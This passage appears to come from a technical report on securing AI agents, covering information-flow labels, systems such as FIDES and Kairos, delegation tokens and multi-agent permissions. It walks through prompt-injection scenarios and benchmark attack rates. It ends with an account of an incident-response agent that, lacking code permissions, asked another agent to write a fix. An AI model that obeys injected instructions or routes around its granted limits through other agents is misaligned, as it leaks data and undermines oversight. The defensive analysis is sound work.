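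Model providers offer fallbacks of their own. A developer using Anthropic's API can have it retry a declined request on another model Anthropic recommends. The data stays with the same provider, but a model the developer's company never tested may answer. According to the documentation for Inspect, evaluation software from UK AISI, the feature works only on Anthropic's own API, and Inspect ignores the setting on the Amazon, Google and Microsoft clouds. The same request to the same model name can therefore get an answer at one endpoint and a refusal at another. In the Claude app, automatic switching is on by default, and Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* says the app labels the response with the model that answered.

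Bedrock can also process a request in a different data-centre region from the one that received it, to handle more traffic. AWS's *Geographic cross-Region inference* says such requests stay within a geography such as the US or the EU, but prompts and answers may leave the original region. If AWS stores them for abuse detection, it does so in the region that processed them. For example, a request sent to northern Virginia may run in Ohio or Oregon. That is acceptable if the company's rule is "within the US", but not if a customer contract limits processing to one region. Bedrock also has global profiles, which an administrator can block with a rule that denies requests with no specified region.

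Tools can bypass the list of permitted endpoints. If the ticket agent's search tool starts using an outside model to rank results, it sends the ticket text to that model without going through the gateway that checks the agent's model calls. Snowflake's functions for summarizing, translating and classifying text also run models, and they didn't fully enforce Snowflake's model access controls until a 2026 update.

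Zhou and Zhang suggest writing an "effect contract" for each tool, which states the data it may send, the recipients and any changes it may make elsewhere. A tool that begins forwarding data creates a new disclosure even if its name and inputs stay the same, so the company would have to approve it again. The contract's accuracy depends on its author, and a vendor may change a tool without telling customers. The company can guard against errors and unannounced changes by limiting each tool's input and the network addresses it can reach.

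### Routing by sensitivity

A company can let a router choose an agent's endpoint according to the data in each prompt, instead of fixing the endpoint in advance. Public prompts might go to a cheap service and Confidential ones to a service with stricter terms. Langiu proposes having a small local model first remove secrets and split the prompt into narrower tasks, then choose a tier according to the remaining risk. On synthetic prompts, this reduced costs by 45% and removed all the personal secrets, such as health data. That success rate doesn't cover institutional secrets, which would include deal terms. One small model that Langiu tried, Qwen 2.5 7B, also failed at removing secrets.

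Routing helps most when an agent handles a wide mix of data. The ticket agent doesn't handle such a mix, since only 800 of the 9,800 tickets it may read are Public or Internal. If another endpoint charged half a cent per summary instead of two cents, routing those 800 tickets to it would save 800 × $0.015 = $12.

Routing would also make labeling errors more harmful. If the company mislabeled 2% of its 9,000 Confidential tickets as Internal, the router would send 180 of them to an endpoint that shouldn't receive them. With one fixed endpoint approved for data up to the agent's ceiling, the same mistakes wouldn't change where the tickets go. A company that wants routing anyway can restrict the router to endpoints on the agent's allowlist, so that an error can't send data to an endpoint outside the list.

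The choice of endpoint also reveals something about the prompt. Chen (2026), in *Sensitive-Topic Leakage Through LLM Routing Metadata*, surveyed eleven gateways, routers and cloud platforms in October. At least six could record who made each request and which model it involved without storing the text. OpenRouter and LiteLLM did so by default, as did AWS's audit log for most direct calls to Bedrock. An organisation that turns off content logging to protect its employees' privacy may still keep these records.

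Chen then measured what such records reveal, using 1.7 million real requests from two public collections of chatbot conversations. The main tests used routers that choose between a strong model and a cheap one to save money. These routers were not designed to sort requests by topic. One of them, RouteLLM, was set to send half of ordinary requests to the strong model. Compared with other requests of similar length, it sent medical requests there 31 percentage points less often, harassment and self-harm requests 19 points less often, and sexual content 10 points more often.

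The pattern becomes clearer over many requests. An observer who saw only 20 of RouteLLM's choices per person could tell someone who often asked medical questions from someone who never did about 71% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing. With a router that sorts requests by subject, the figure was 92%, which Chen considers an upper estimate. The medical results are exploratory because the labels were unreliable. Another AI system checked the requests that a model had marked as medical in this collection and judged that only about 70% were, below the 85% Chen had required.

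Routing by sensitivity leaks information more directly, because the endpoint's name reveals the classification. Anyone who sees in a log that an employee's last five prompts went to the endpoint for Restricted data can tell that the employee is working on something Restricted, even if the log omits the text of the prompts. Chen found that a router could hide topics by sending each category to the strong model equally often, with little loss of accuracy if the categories were correct. That defence can't work here, because this router is meant to treat the classifications differently. The company would have to restrict access to the routing log and delete old entries.

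The ticket agent's fixed list avoids most of this leak, because every logged call goes to the summary endpoint. But if ticket 4127 has no model call and an employee wrote its summary by hand, someone comparing the gateway's log with the ticket system could still guess that the ticket was Restricted.

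## Tracking data sensitivity while the agent works

The ceiling controls what the ticket agent reads but not where the information goes afterwards. A summary of a Confidential ticket contains some of the same customer details, so the summary is Confidential too. The ceiling doesn't stop the agent from saving that summary where people cleared only for Internal data can read it.

The company therefore has to carry the label forward from what the agent reads to what it writes, which is called information-flow control. In ordinary programs, developers can often trace which input affected which output, but any word of a language model's answer may depend on any part of its prompt. The safe assumption is that the answer is as sensitive as the most sensitive thing in the prompt.

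### Two rules and three tickets

The harness can apply this assumption with the session label, the highest classification the agent has read so far in the current run. The label starts at 0. Each time the agent reads something, the harness applies the update rule:

new session label = max(old session label, label of what the agent read)

Before the agent sends or saves anything, the harness applies the release rule:

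session label ≤ destination's limit

The limit for a model endpoint is its input limit. The limit for a ticket's summary field is the ticket's classification, because anyone who may read the ticket can also read the summary. The ticket agent's session label can never exceed 2, because the ceiling keeps out anything higher.

Suppose the agent summarizes three tickets in one run, labeled Internal (1), Confidential (2) and Internal (1):

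| Ticket | Label | Session label after reading | Send to the summary endpoint | Save the summary in the ticket |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | max(0, 1) = 1 | 1 ≤ 2, permit | 1 ≤ 1, permit |
| B | 2 | max(1, 2) = 2 | 2 ≤ 2, permit | 2 ≤ 2, permit |
| C | 1 | max(2, 1) = 2 | 2 ≤ 2, permit | 2 > 1, refuse |

Ticket C contains nothing above Internal, but ticket B is still in the agent's context when the model summarizes C, so the summary might include a detail from B. The refusal prevents that leak but also blocks harmless summaries of C. If the agent had read B last, it could have saved all three summaries.

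Some tools read and send data in a single call. *APPA* (Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a tool that reads a confidential ledger and emails it to an outsider. If the agent has read only Public data so far, a check of the current session label would allow the email. The harness has to check the label that the call will produce, which is the higher of the session label and the ledger's label.

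A label can also be a list of permitted readers instead of a level. Microsoft's *Information-flow control* describes an assistant that answers email for an employee called Alex. It reads a preview of the quarterly sales from Priya, then a question from Marco, who may not see the sales figures yet. Anything the assistant writes next may go only to people who could read both emails:

{Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}

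The assistant therefore can't reply to Marco without approval. If Priya had copied Marco on her email, the result would be {Alex, Marco} and the assistant could send the reply. The four-level ladder can't distinguish these cases, because both emails might be Confidential and Marco might be cleared for Confidential data.

### What rising labels cost

The session label never falls during a run, so a long run loses access to destinations it still needs, a problem researchers call label creep. Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, simulated it on thousands of random tasks, each with up to 20 interdependent tool calls. They marked some calls as sources of sensitive data and counted how many calls ran under a high label. The simulation contained no language model, so it measured how labels spread through a group of agents,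 not how well any agent works.

With five agents and four sensitive calls, the share of high-label calls was about 5 percentage points higher when every message went through a coordinator than when agents communicated directly. An agent that passes sensitive data along also takes on its label.

Splitting the work among more agents reduced the problem, because each agent has its own context, but it also created more connections to monitor. If every agent can contact every other, 5 agents have 10 connections and 20 agents have 190. Concentrating the sensitive tools in a few agents also helped. The company could do something similar by sending Confidential tickets to one copy of the ticket agent and Internal tickets to another, which would let all three summaries through. No layout in the simulation eliminated the loss, and Gregory and colleagues conclude that agents also need a way to lower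 labels.

### Keeping a run useful

The simplest remedy for the ticket agent is to start a fresh run for each ticket, with an empty context and a session label of 0. Reading ticket C then raises the label to 1, and the agent can save its summary. The harness also has to clear the agent's memory and any cached answers, or details from ticket B could enter the new run without their label. A fresh run doesn't help when the agent needs both tickets at once, for instance because customer C reports the same fault as customer B.

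An agent that needs to read something sensitive in the middle of a longer job can use a temporary branch. In APPA, the branch starts with a copy of the main run's transcript and its label. Whatever the agent reads there raises only the branch's label. The agent can then discard the branch or return an answer, with its own label, to the main run. If the branch copied the transcript but started with a label of 0, Confidential text in the transcript would be treated as Public. Discarding a branch doesn't undo the agent's external actions, such as sending an email.

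Kravchenko and colleagues tested how much such remedies help in 20 simulated corporate workflows. An agent using GPT-5.6 Luna completed 88% of its runs with all the remedies available, 56.5% without branches, and 35% without the system's suggestions for getting past a refusal. No attack succeeded in any of these versions.

The harness can also label individual values and keep the sensitive ones out of the model's context. The model receives a name such as `#ticket_B` in place of the text and can pass that name to a tool, so the session label doesn't rise. This works only when the model can choose its next step without the text. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* calls it an open challenge to decide which parts of a context to label separately, because the model processes text from every source as one stream.

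If the agent needs to know something about the contents, a restricted output format can limit what it learns. For example, if a manager wants a count of Confidential tickets that concern billing, a separate model could read each ticket and answer only yes or no, which leaves no room for an account number or an injected instruction. But the answer still comes from Confidential data. Kravchenko and colleagues stress that a fixed format does not declassify anything by itself, so someone has to decide that the answer may carry a lower label. Asking more questions can also reveal more. Twenty yes-or-no answers about one ticket can distinguish 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 possibilities, enough to identify any six-digit account number.

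*Agent libOS* (2026) notes that rules for declassification, the authorized lowering of a label, can specify what is released, who may release it, where and when. Each release in Agent libOS works once, for one actor, one destination and one exact piece of content. Suppose ticket B contains a workaround that belongs on an Internal help page. An employee with the necessary authority could remove the customer's details, read the final text and approve only that text for the page. The session label should stay at 2, because the agent's context still contains the whole ticket.

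A company may not want a person to approve every release. Microsoft's sample policy for a chat channel lets an agent share a message with new readers if nothing untrusted has influenced the request. A prompt injection can't trigger such a release, because the injected text would make the context untrusted. The model could still share something by mistake, so the company should require a person to approve any release of deal terms.

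### How FIDES works

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) presents FIDES, a system by Microsoft researchers that combines several of these remedies. FIDES gives each piece of data two labels. The confidentiality label limits who may read the data. The integrity label records whether the data is trusted, and data is untrusted if an attacker could have written it. A customer's ticket, for example, is both Confidential and untrusted. When FIDES combines data, the result takes the more restrictive label of each kind, so one untrusted source makes the whole result untrusted.

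The planner is the part of the harness that decides whether to query the model, call a tool or finish. When a tool returns data that would raise the context's label, the planner stores the data as a variable and shows the model only the variable's name. Other data goes into the context as usual. If the company ran the ticket agent on FIDES, it could summarize ticket 4127 like this:

1. The model asks for the ticket. The planner stores the text as `#ticket`.
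2. The model asks a second, quarantined model to summarize `#ticket`. The quarantined model has no tools, so an instruction hidden in the ticket can't make it call the contract endpoint. The planner stores its answer as `#summary`.
3. The model asks to save `#summary` in ticket 4127. The planner checks the policies, inserts the text and makes the call.

The main model never reads the ticket, so the customer can't influence its choice of tools, but the ticket could still cause the quarantined model to write an empty or false summary.

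For some tasks, the main model needs information from the ticket, such as whether the customer wants a call back. The quarantined model can answer yes or no, and the main model can inspect that answer. FIDES records the answer's format alongside its labels, so a policy can allow an untrusted yes or no where it would reject untrusted free text. The main model can also inspect the full ticket, but then the context takes on the ticket's labels.

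A policy engine checks each tool call before it runs. One basic policy permits a consequential action, such as a payment, only if untrusted data hasn't influenced it. Another permits the agent to send data only if everyone who can read the destination is allowed to read the data. This is the release rule stated in terms of readers. The second policy limits what an attacker can learn, but it doesn't stop the attacker from steering the agent.

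FIDES controls direct flows of data but not what someone can infer from the agent's behaviour. If an agent emails a supplier only when a customer's account is overdue, the supplier learns this from getting an email, even if the email doesn't mention it. Costa and colleagues accept this gap because closing it would stop an agent that had read anything secret from using most tools with visible effects.

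Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) object in *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow* that a reviewer can't tell whether a small value that FIDES lets through is an intended release or a leak. They designed a programming language for agents, LLMbda, in which every change to a label is an explicit instruction. They proved, using the proof checker Lean, that LLMbda programs also control indirect flows, although whether a program finishes can still reveal information. Their agent resisted the attack in all but 2 of 1,296 runs on simulated banking tasks.

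### What FIDES costs in completed tasks

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, the collection of simulated attacks that Shi and colleagues used for Progent. AgentDojo has 97 user tasks and 36 attack tasks in four settings: an office workspace, travel booking, banking and the chat service Slack. Costa and colleagues paired each user task with every attack task in the same setting and averaged the results over five runs. The attacker knew which tools the agent had and hid instructions in data the agent would read, telling it to use those tools.

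With GPT-4o and no policy checks, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary planner and 21 against FIDES. With the checks on, none succeeded against either. These counts leave out cases that the researchers reclassified by hand, for example because AgentDojo can count an attempted call as a success even if the policy blocks it. The checks alone therefore stopped the attacks, and the main benefit of hiding data in variables was that the agent could finish more tasks. The figures below, for OpenAI's o1, give the percentage of tasks completed when nobody was attacking:

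| Setup | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary planner, no checks | 70.0 | 82.0 | 96.2 | 87.6 |
| Ordinary planner with checks | 48.0 | 75.0 | 37.5 | 17.1 |
| FIDES with checks | 64.5 | 68.0 | 56.2 | 54.3 |

On average across the four settings, the checks reduced task completion from 84% to 44%, and FIDES raised it to 61%. With the weaker GPT-4o, FIDES gained only 8 points over the ordinary planner with checks, partly because the model confused variable names or made unnecessary calls. Some of the remaining failures are intentional, because many banking tasks ask the agent to follow instructions in a file, which the policy forbids when the file is untrusted.

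AgentDojo has no labels of its own, so the researchers marked a field as untrusted if at least one attack in the benchmark used it. A real company would usually have worse labels, because it doesn't know in advance where attackers will put their text. The tests also hid data only because it was untrusted, not because it was confidential. They are therefore weaker evidence about how well variables would keep the ticket agent's session label from rising.

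The later paper *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) suggests that better planning can recover more tasks. Its planner takes the policies into account when choosing steps. It completed more tasks with less human help than earlier systems that enforced the same policies without giving the planner access to them.

Kravchenko and colleagues reported much worse results for FIDES in their corporate workflows. Two versions they configured completed 36–46% of tasks, and 26–35% of attacks succeeded. APPA completed 87–91% of tasks and stopped every attack. But their FIDES policies left out rules that the workflows tested, such as exactly who may receive a file and which step must come first. The gap therefore reflects the policies at least as much as the method of tracking labels.

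### Kairos and labels at the system boundary

FIDES needs a harness that the company can modify, which rules out many commercial agents. A script that an agent writes and runs may also bypass checks on the agent's tools. *KAIROS* (Hempel, Loose and colleagues, October 2026) puts the whole agent in a virtual machine and checks the files and network requests that cross the machine's boundary. These checks treat tool calls and scripts the same way, because both end in a file operation or a request.

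At the boundary, Kairos can't trace how the model turned what it read into what it wrote, so it has to re-establish the labels by comparing values. It keeps one record of values from trusted sources, such as the user's request, and another of values from sensitive sources. When the agent sends an email, Kairos checks whether the recipient's address matches a trusted value, ignoring capitalization and spaces. It also searches the email for sensitive values that the recipient isn't cleared to receive.

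Kairos refuses an action that a rule forbids, releases one that passes both checks, and defers the rest. While an action is deferred, the agent continues with a temporary copy of its files, or with a stand-in for the reply to a held request, and Kairos monitors what happens next. Before the action becomes irreversible, a person or a separate language model decides whether to release it. Hempel and colleagues call this decision-maker the oracle. If the agent needs a real reply, such as the contents of a web page, the oracle has to decide before the request goes out.

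In the paper's example, a web guide tells a coding agent to install a small program that runs whenever the agent saves its work to the project's history. The program might be legitimate, so Kairos holds the change. When the program runs, it tries to send out a private key, and the oracle then discards the change.

On AgentDojo with GPT-4.1, Kairos stopped most attacks without reducing the number of completed tasks. Hempel and colleagues also ran Progent and CaMeL, a system that writes a program from the user's request and tracks labels as the program runs:

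| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed without an attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.0% | 82.7% |
| Progent | 11.5% | 78.2% |
| CaMeL | 0.2% | 38.0% |
| Kairos | 2.7% | 85.1% |

When Kairos refused every action it would have deferred to the oracle, about as many attacks succeeded as with the oracle, but the agent completed only 42.7% of tasks. Nearly all the security therefore came from the fixed policy, while the oracle let the agent complete tasks that the policy alone would have blocked. The oracle declassifies data that the policy would have held back, and an attacker can try to persuade it to do so. When an attacker used a language model to rewrite each injection over six rounds, 8.8% of attacks succeeded against Kairos, compared with 52.4% against an agent with no defence.

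Deferral works less well in long tasks. An approval covers only one action, so Kairos defers the next action that uses the same untrusted value. In one set of open-ended tasks run under attack, the agent completed 37.1% with Kairos and 55.5% without it. The benchmarks used simulated tools, so Hempel and colleagues connected Kairos to the simulated calls and did not test its security at a real machine boundary.

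Value matching works better for email addresses and keys than for summaries. If a ticket mentions "a twelve per cent discount" and the agent sends "12% off" to an outside service, Kairos may find no match. A session label would still block the message, because it doesn't depend on the wording. Kairos also allows all traffic to the agent's model provider, so it can't replace the endpoint allowlist.

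### Cloudflare's Trust Ratchet

The update rule works only if the new label takes effect before the agent can act on what it has read. This is easy to ensure when an agent makes one call at a time. But suppose an agent reads a Confidential ticket while a connection to an outside chat service is open. If the ticket reaches the model before the network controls receive the new label, the agent can send the ticket's contents through that connection.

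Silverlock addresses this with the Trust Ratchet, part of the Cloudflare design that includes the Grant Review Loop. The company decides in advance which events count as protected and which capabilities each one removes. When a tool returns protected data, the harness holds the response. The components that enforce the limits stop using the old permissions, clear their cached decisions and confirm the change, and the network closes connections that are no longer allowed. The harness gives the data to the model only after every component has confirmed, so the response stays blocked if one doesn't reply.

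Silverlock's example is an agent that compares a payment processor's report with two company ledgers every night. It starts with permission to open support cases with the processor. Because the report is protected, the ratchet removes access to the processor and its support desk before the model reads the report. One of the ledgers contains an injected instruction to attach the full account history to a support case. When the agent tries to do this, the harness blocks it. The agent can still post its result to the finance team's channel, but only as a status and some totals, with no free text.

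Once a capability is removed, not even a person can restore it during the task. Work that needs it has to start as a new task. Protected data that enters the new task keeps its classification unless an authorized step lowers it. This is stricter than Kairos, where the oracle can approve an exception and let the same run continue.

According to Silverlock, the ratchet doesn't prove that every permitted output is safe. Data can still leak if an attacker controls an approved destination, if the output format allows too much, or if the agent finds a path that the controls don't cover. A broad policy will also block legitimate work. Silverlock doesn't report any tests, so the effect on how many tasks agents complete is unknown.

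### When the labels are wrong

All these systems depend on labels or lists of sensitive sources that someone else supplies. If the deal terms attached to ticket 4127 are labeled Internal instead of Restricted, the ceiling lets the agent read them, and the session label rises only to 1. The release rule then lets the agent put them in an Internal ticket's summary.

Costa and colleagues assume that data arrives with a label or that software can infer one. For example, they infer an email's permitted readers from its sender and recipients, although the sender may have shared it more widely. Microsoft has since added FIDES to its Agent Framework as an experimental feature, and developers must label each data source themselves. When Microsoft announced the feature in May 2026, in *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent*, it warned that the framework would treat the output of an unlabeled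 tool as trusted and public.

The documentation now says the default is untrusted and public. Microsoft describes this as failing closed, which is true for integrity but not for confidentiality. If a developer forgot to label the tool that reads the deals database, the agent could send the tool's output to destinations approved only for public data. The company can prevent this by setting the default confidentiality to the highest level.

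Kairos has the same weakness, because it treats any source missing from the policy as public. It also assumes that the agent doesn't disguise values, for instance by encoding an account number before sending it. The Trust Ratchet has a safer default, since a task with unclassified inputs starts with restricted capabilities or doesn't start. If the classification depends on a response's contents, the harness holds the response until a classifier has checked it. But the classifier in the earlier example missed 10 of 200 Restricted tickets, and the ratchet would treat those ten as Confidential.

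Microsoft's version of FIDES has a dry-run mode that tracks labels without blocking anything. A company can use it to find labels that are too high, because the log records the calls that the policy would have refused. Dry-run mode won't find the deal terms wrongly marked Internal, because a label that is too low causes no refusals.

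## Keeping the limits when the agent acts for users or uses other agents

The limits described so far are for a ticket agent that works through a queue by itself. Employees may also send it requests in a chat window, and it may exchange requests with other agents. In both cases, the run also involves the permissions of the employee or the other agent, and the company has to decide how these combine with the ticket agent's own.

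### Acting for itself and acting for a user

An agent acts under its own authority when its job starts the run. For example, the queue assigns ticket 4127, and the agent summarizes it using the permissions in its own record. It acts for a user when an employee's request starts the run and the answer goes back to that employee.

An agent acting on its own behalf gets a token in its own name. When an agent acts for a user, in the approach Kasselman and colleagues describe, the user first logs in and approves the access, and the token then identifies both the user and the agent. The service that receives the token must take both identities into account.

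An agent acting for a user should be able to do only what both of them may do:

- operations = operations(agent) ∩ operations(user)
- endpoints = endpoints(agent) ∩ endpoints(user)
- ceiling = min(ceiling(agent), ceiling(user))

Suppose a company lawyer opens ticket 4127 and asks the ticket agent to draft a renewal contract. The lawyer may use the contract endpoint and has clearance for Restricted data:

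| Limit | Lawyer | Ticket agent | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operations | Read tickets, request summaries, draft contracts | Read the assigned ticket, request a summary, save it | Read the assigned ticket, request a summary |
| Endpoints | {summary, contract} | {summary} | {summary} |
| Ceiling | 3 | 2 | min(3, 2) = 2 |

The policy engine refuses the draft because drafting isn't a shared operation, the contract endpoint isn't a shared endpoint, and a Restricted answer exceeds the shared ceiling. The refusal matters because the ticket agent has just read a customer's text, so the policy engine can't determine whether the lawyer or the customer caused the request. The lawyer can still get the same draft by calling the contract endpoint directly.

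The rule also keeps users from seeing data above their clearance. If a trainee with Internal clearance asks for a summary of a Confidential ticket, the shared ceiling is min(2, 1) = 1 and the policy engine refuses. If the engine checked only the agent's ceiling, the trainee could use the agent to read a ticket they can't open directly, which would make the agent a confused deputy.

Okta's *What is the AI last-mile problem?* illustrates the rule with a bot that looks up salaries. Through the same bot, an ordinary employee can see only their own salary, a compliance officer can see everyone's, and the chief financial officer can also change them, because each user has different permissions. Okta also includes the resource's policy in the intersection, so the salary database can refuse a request that both the bot and the employee are permitted to make.

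### How token exchange names the agent and the user

To apply the rule, a service has to know who is asking and for whom. OAuth token exchange can provide this. Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, in *RFC 8693*, define it as a way to trade one token for another:

1. The harness sends the authorization server the lawyer's token and the agent's own token, with the name of the service it wants to call and the permissions it wants.
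2. The server checks both tokens against its policy.
3. The server issues a new token for that service.

If the lawyer had asked for a summary, the new token might contain this:

```
{
  "sub":   "lawyer@company.example",
  "act":   { "sub": "support/ticket-agent" },
  "aud":   "summary-endpoint",
  "scope": "summarize"
}
```

The `sub` entry at the top identifies the lawyer, whose authority the agent is using. The `act` entry, short for "actor", identifies the agent making the request. Jones and colleagues call this arrangement delegation. They also allow impersonation, in which the token names only the lawyer. The contract endpoint would then accept the ticket agent's call as the lawyer's own and would not check the agent's allowlist, because the token doesn't identify the agent.

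Naming the user and the agent in a token doesn't limit their permissions. The new token may carry fewer permissions than the old one, but the standard doesn't require it. The company therefore has to program the authorization server to work out which permissions the user and agent share, or have the service look up both records. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026), a proposal to the IETF, recommends that services check the user and current actor as a pair before sensitive access, but leaves each company to decide which agents may act for which users.

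McGuinness also warns against identifying the acting agent by the token's client name, which is where Kasselman and colleagues put the agent's identity. One registered chat application may run ten agents, which would all have the same client name.

A larger gap appears when a request passes through several agents. Suppose the ticket agent forwards the lawyer's request to the sales department's contract assistant, which exchanges the token again. The new token names the contract assistant as the actor and keeps the ticket agent in a nested entry as history. Jones and colleagues forbid services to use nested entries in access decisions. The contract endpoint therefore checks only the lawyer and the contract assistant, and permits the call because both may use it. *Bounded Agents* points out that recording a chain of delegation doesn't narrow it. The authorization server could have prevented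 this at the second exchange by refusing to trade a token that only permitted summaries for one that permitted drafting.

Revoking the lawyer's token may also leave later tokens in the chain working, because a token exchange creates no lasting link between the old token and the new one.

### Tokens that can only be narrowed

With token exchange, the authorization server must take part every time one agent hands work to another. *Attenuating Authorization Tokens for Agentic Delegation Chains* (Niyikiza, 2026) proposes tokens that an agent can narrow without the server. Each token lists the tools its holder may use and the arguments permitted for each tool. The holder can sign a child token with the same permissions or fewer.

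For example, the ticket agent might ask a translation agent to translate ticket 4127. The ticket agent's token permits it to read that ticket, request a summary and save it. The translation agent's child token permits only reading the ticket. When the translation agent presents the chain of tokens, the ticket system verifies every signature, starting from the original issuer's public key. It rejects the request if any token permits more or lasts longer than its parent, or exceeds the maximum number of steps. If the translation agent tried to add the contract endpoint, the check would fail because the parent token doesn't include it.

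The ticket system can do all this without contacting the issuer. But as with any limits stored in a token, a change to them may not take effect until the token expires.

*The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026) also narrows spending limits, but the sum of the helpers' limits has to stay within what the agent has left. Checking each limit separately isn't enough. If the ticket agent has $1 left and gives each of three helpers a limit of $0.50, each limit is below $1, but together they permit $1.50 of spending.

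Two older designs, macaroons and Biscuit, already let holders narrow their tokens. Niyikiza's proposal, a single-author draft that expires on 17 December 2026, adds proof that the presenter holds the right key and a fixed vocabulary for restricting tool arguments. According to another draft, IETF's *Credential Delegation for AI Agents* (2026), several dozen drafts now address some part of agent identity or delegation. In June 2026 the IETF's OAuth working group formally added agents acting for users to its remit.

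### ServiceNow's role masking

ServiceNow, whose software runs support desks and other company workflows, already applies an intersection rule to roles. Its *ACLs, role masking, and user identities in AI Agent Studio* (2026) describes agents that run as a "dynamic user", starting with the roles of the person who invoked them. The agent keeps only the roles that are also on its role mask, a list of permitted roles.

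A workflow, an agent within it and certain tools can each have a mask. Suppose the lawyer has three roles, the workflow's mask permits two of them and the agent's mask permits one:

{legal, contract editor, ticket reader} ∩ {contract editor, ticket reader} ∩ {ticket reader} = {ticket reader}

Before applying each mask, the platform checks an access control list to decide whether the caller may use that workflow, agent or tool. These lists don't control what an agent does once it is running, though ServiceNow says customers often assume they do.

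An administrator can instead configure an agent to run as an "AI user", a fixed identity with fixed roles and no mask. If a masked workflow calls such an agent, the agent uses all of the AI user's roles, including any that the workflow's mask removed. The access control list therefore has to keep out unsuitable callers. Masks also cover only roles, so the company would still need to enforce the shared ceiling and the limits on endpoints separately.

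### Should an agent inherit the user's identity?

*A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) holds that an agent should act with the user's permissions instead of its own higher ones. That would stop the trainee from reading Confidential tickets through the agent.

Snowflake's *The Agentic Reckoning* (2026) argues for "delegation, not impersonation". This agrees with Thakker, who ruled out letting an agent log in as an employee because the agent inherits all of that person's access. Okta adds that a service can't identify which agent is using a borrowed token, so the security team can't block one agent without blocking the user. Okta sells an identity product for agents, but its objection follows directly from how impersonation works.

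Clinton (2026), Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, writes in *Zero risk isn't the job* that Anthropic runs single-purpose agents, such as one that triages tickets, under service accounts with no human identity attached. Personal assistants use the employee's credentials, and the employee is accountable for the result. Clinton warns about the cases in between, where an agent uses a person's identity in systems that the person isn't watching, because it becomes unclear who is accountable.

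Much of this disagreement comes from conflating whose permissions limit the agent with whose name goes in the log. The intersection rule limits the agent by both sets of permissions, and a delegation token records both names. Together they address the concerns about the trainee and inherited access, but not Clinton's, because a token with the lawyer's name shows that the lawyer authorized the run, not that the lawyer saw what the agent did.

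The ticket agent should therefore use only its own identity when it works through the queue, and add an employee's identity only while that employee is waiting for an answer. If the lawyer wants a report every Monday, the company should make the report part of the agent's own job, with a sponsor, instead of keeping the lawyer's token for months.

### Asking another agent to make the call

The ticket agent's role includes no operation for contacting other agents. Suppose the company adds one so that the agent can ask a billing agent about invoices, but the new permission lets it message any agent. An attacker then submits a ticket with instructions for the ticket agent to ask the contract assistant for a draft renewal. The contract assistant calls the contract endpoint with its own credentials and sends back terms from past deals.

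*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) considers agents built on language models particularly prone to accepting such requests. Developers generally don't train models to question the authority behind a prompt, and a message from another agent arrives as a prompt.

Several reasonable checks miss this route:

| Check | Does it stop the draft? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Ticket agent's endpoint allowlist | No | The ticket agent never calls the contract endpoint |
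| Contract endpoint's check of its caller | No | The contract assistant may call it |
| Proof of the sender's identity | No | The message really does come from the ticket agent |
| Limits carried along the chain | Yes | The ticket agent can't pass on an endpoint it may not use |
| Contract assistant's list of permitted requesters | Yes | Only sales and legal staff may request drafts |
| Ticket agent's ceiling, applied to the reply | Partly | The harness withholds the Restricted draft, but a copy may remain in the contract system |

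Carrying the limits along extends the intersection rule to every step. If C₁ to Cₖ are the permissions handed over at each step, *Agent-ZTA* (2026) states the established rule as:

authority at the end of the chain ⊆ C₁ ∩ C₂ ∩ … ∩ Cₖ

The ticket agent's endpoints are {summary} and the contract assistant's are {contract}, so the intersection is empty and the contract assistant can't call any model on the ticket agent's behalf. This restriction holds only if the contract assistant's harness uses the limits that came with the request instead of falling back on the assistant's standing credentials.

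The contract assistant's list of permitted requesters also has to be kept outside its model. Telling the model in its prompt to serve only sales and legal staff would be as weak as any other instruction.

Strict narrowing can block useful work, because agents often ask for help with things they can't do themselves. The billing agent couldn't check an invoice for the ticket agent unless the ticket agent could read invoices too. In *The Agent Operating System (AOS)*, an agent that needs broader authority gets a new grant from an independent authority. For example, the head of finance could let the billing agent tell the ticket agent only whether an invoice on the assigned ticket is correct. The billing agent would look up the invoice under its own authority.

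An instruction can also reach the contract assistant without any request from the ticket agent. For example, a salesperson might ask the assistant to review an account, and the assistant might read a summary by the ticket agent that contains a customer's hidden instruction. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* separates the record of who delegated authority to whom from the record of where content came from. The ticket agent appears only in the content record, so the intersection doesn't include its limits. Catching this case requires labels on the content, such as the integrity labels in FIDES.

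Common frameworks for building agents don't authorize each tool call by default. *Delegation Without Trust* (Dantuluri and Sundi, 2026) found that three of them, LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen, don't limit delegation either. The Model Context Protocol's authorization rules offer partial protection but don't narrow permissions at each step. Dantuluri and Sundi ran an attack scenario on LangGraph and relied on code or documentation for the others.

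They also built a broker that issues a narrower token each time one agent delegates to another. In 2,000 simulated scenarios with 8,100 possible actions, a compromised helper that shared its parent's token could take all 8,100, compared with an average of 1.5 with the broker. This improvement follows largely from the design, since each token lists only the actions in the helper's task. Both authors also work for VotalAI, which sells a similar product. The timing result is more informative, because a decision took only about 2.6 microseconds, which is too short a delay to justify skipping the check.

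When the company stops an agent, it also has to stop the work that agent delegated. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* warns of "orphaned instances", which keep running after someone shuts down their supervisor. If the security team ends the ticket agent's run because of a malicious ticket, the billing agent may still be working on a request that the ticket caused.

### Anthropic's incident-response agent

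Anthropic has described an agent that took the indirect route with no attacker involved. According to Clinton, the agent helps employees respond to problems in the company's live systems. It could read production logs, use Slack and draft a report in Google Docs, but it had no permission to change code.

In November 2025 Anthropic moved the agent from Claude Opus 4 to Claude Opus 4.5 without changing its tools, permissions or prompts. During an incident soon afterwards, the agent found the cause and, before the on-call employee arrived, sent a Slack message asking another agent that could write code for a fix. The second agent wrote one and submitted it as a pull request (a proposed code change), which an employee reviewed before it went into production.

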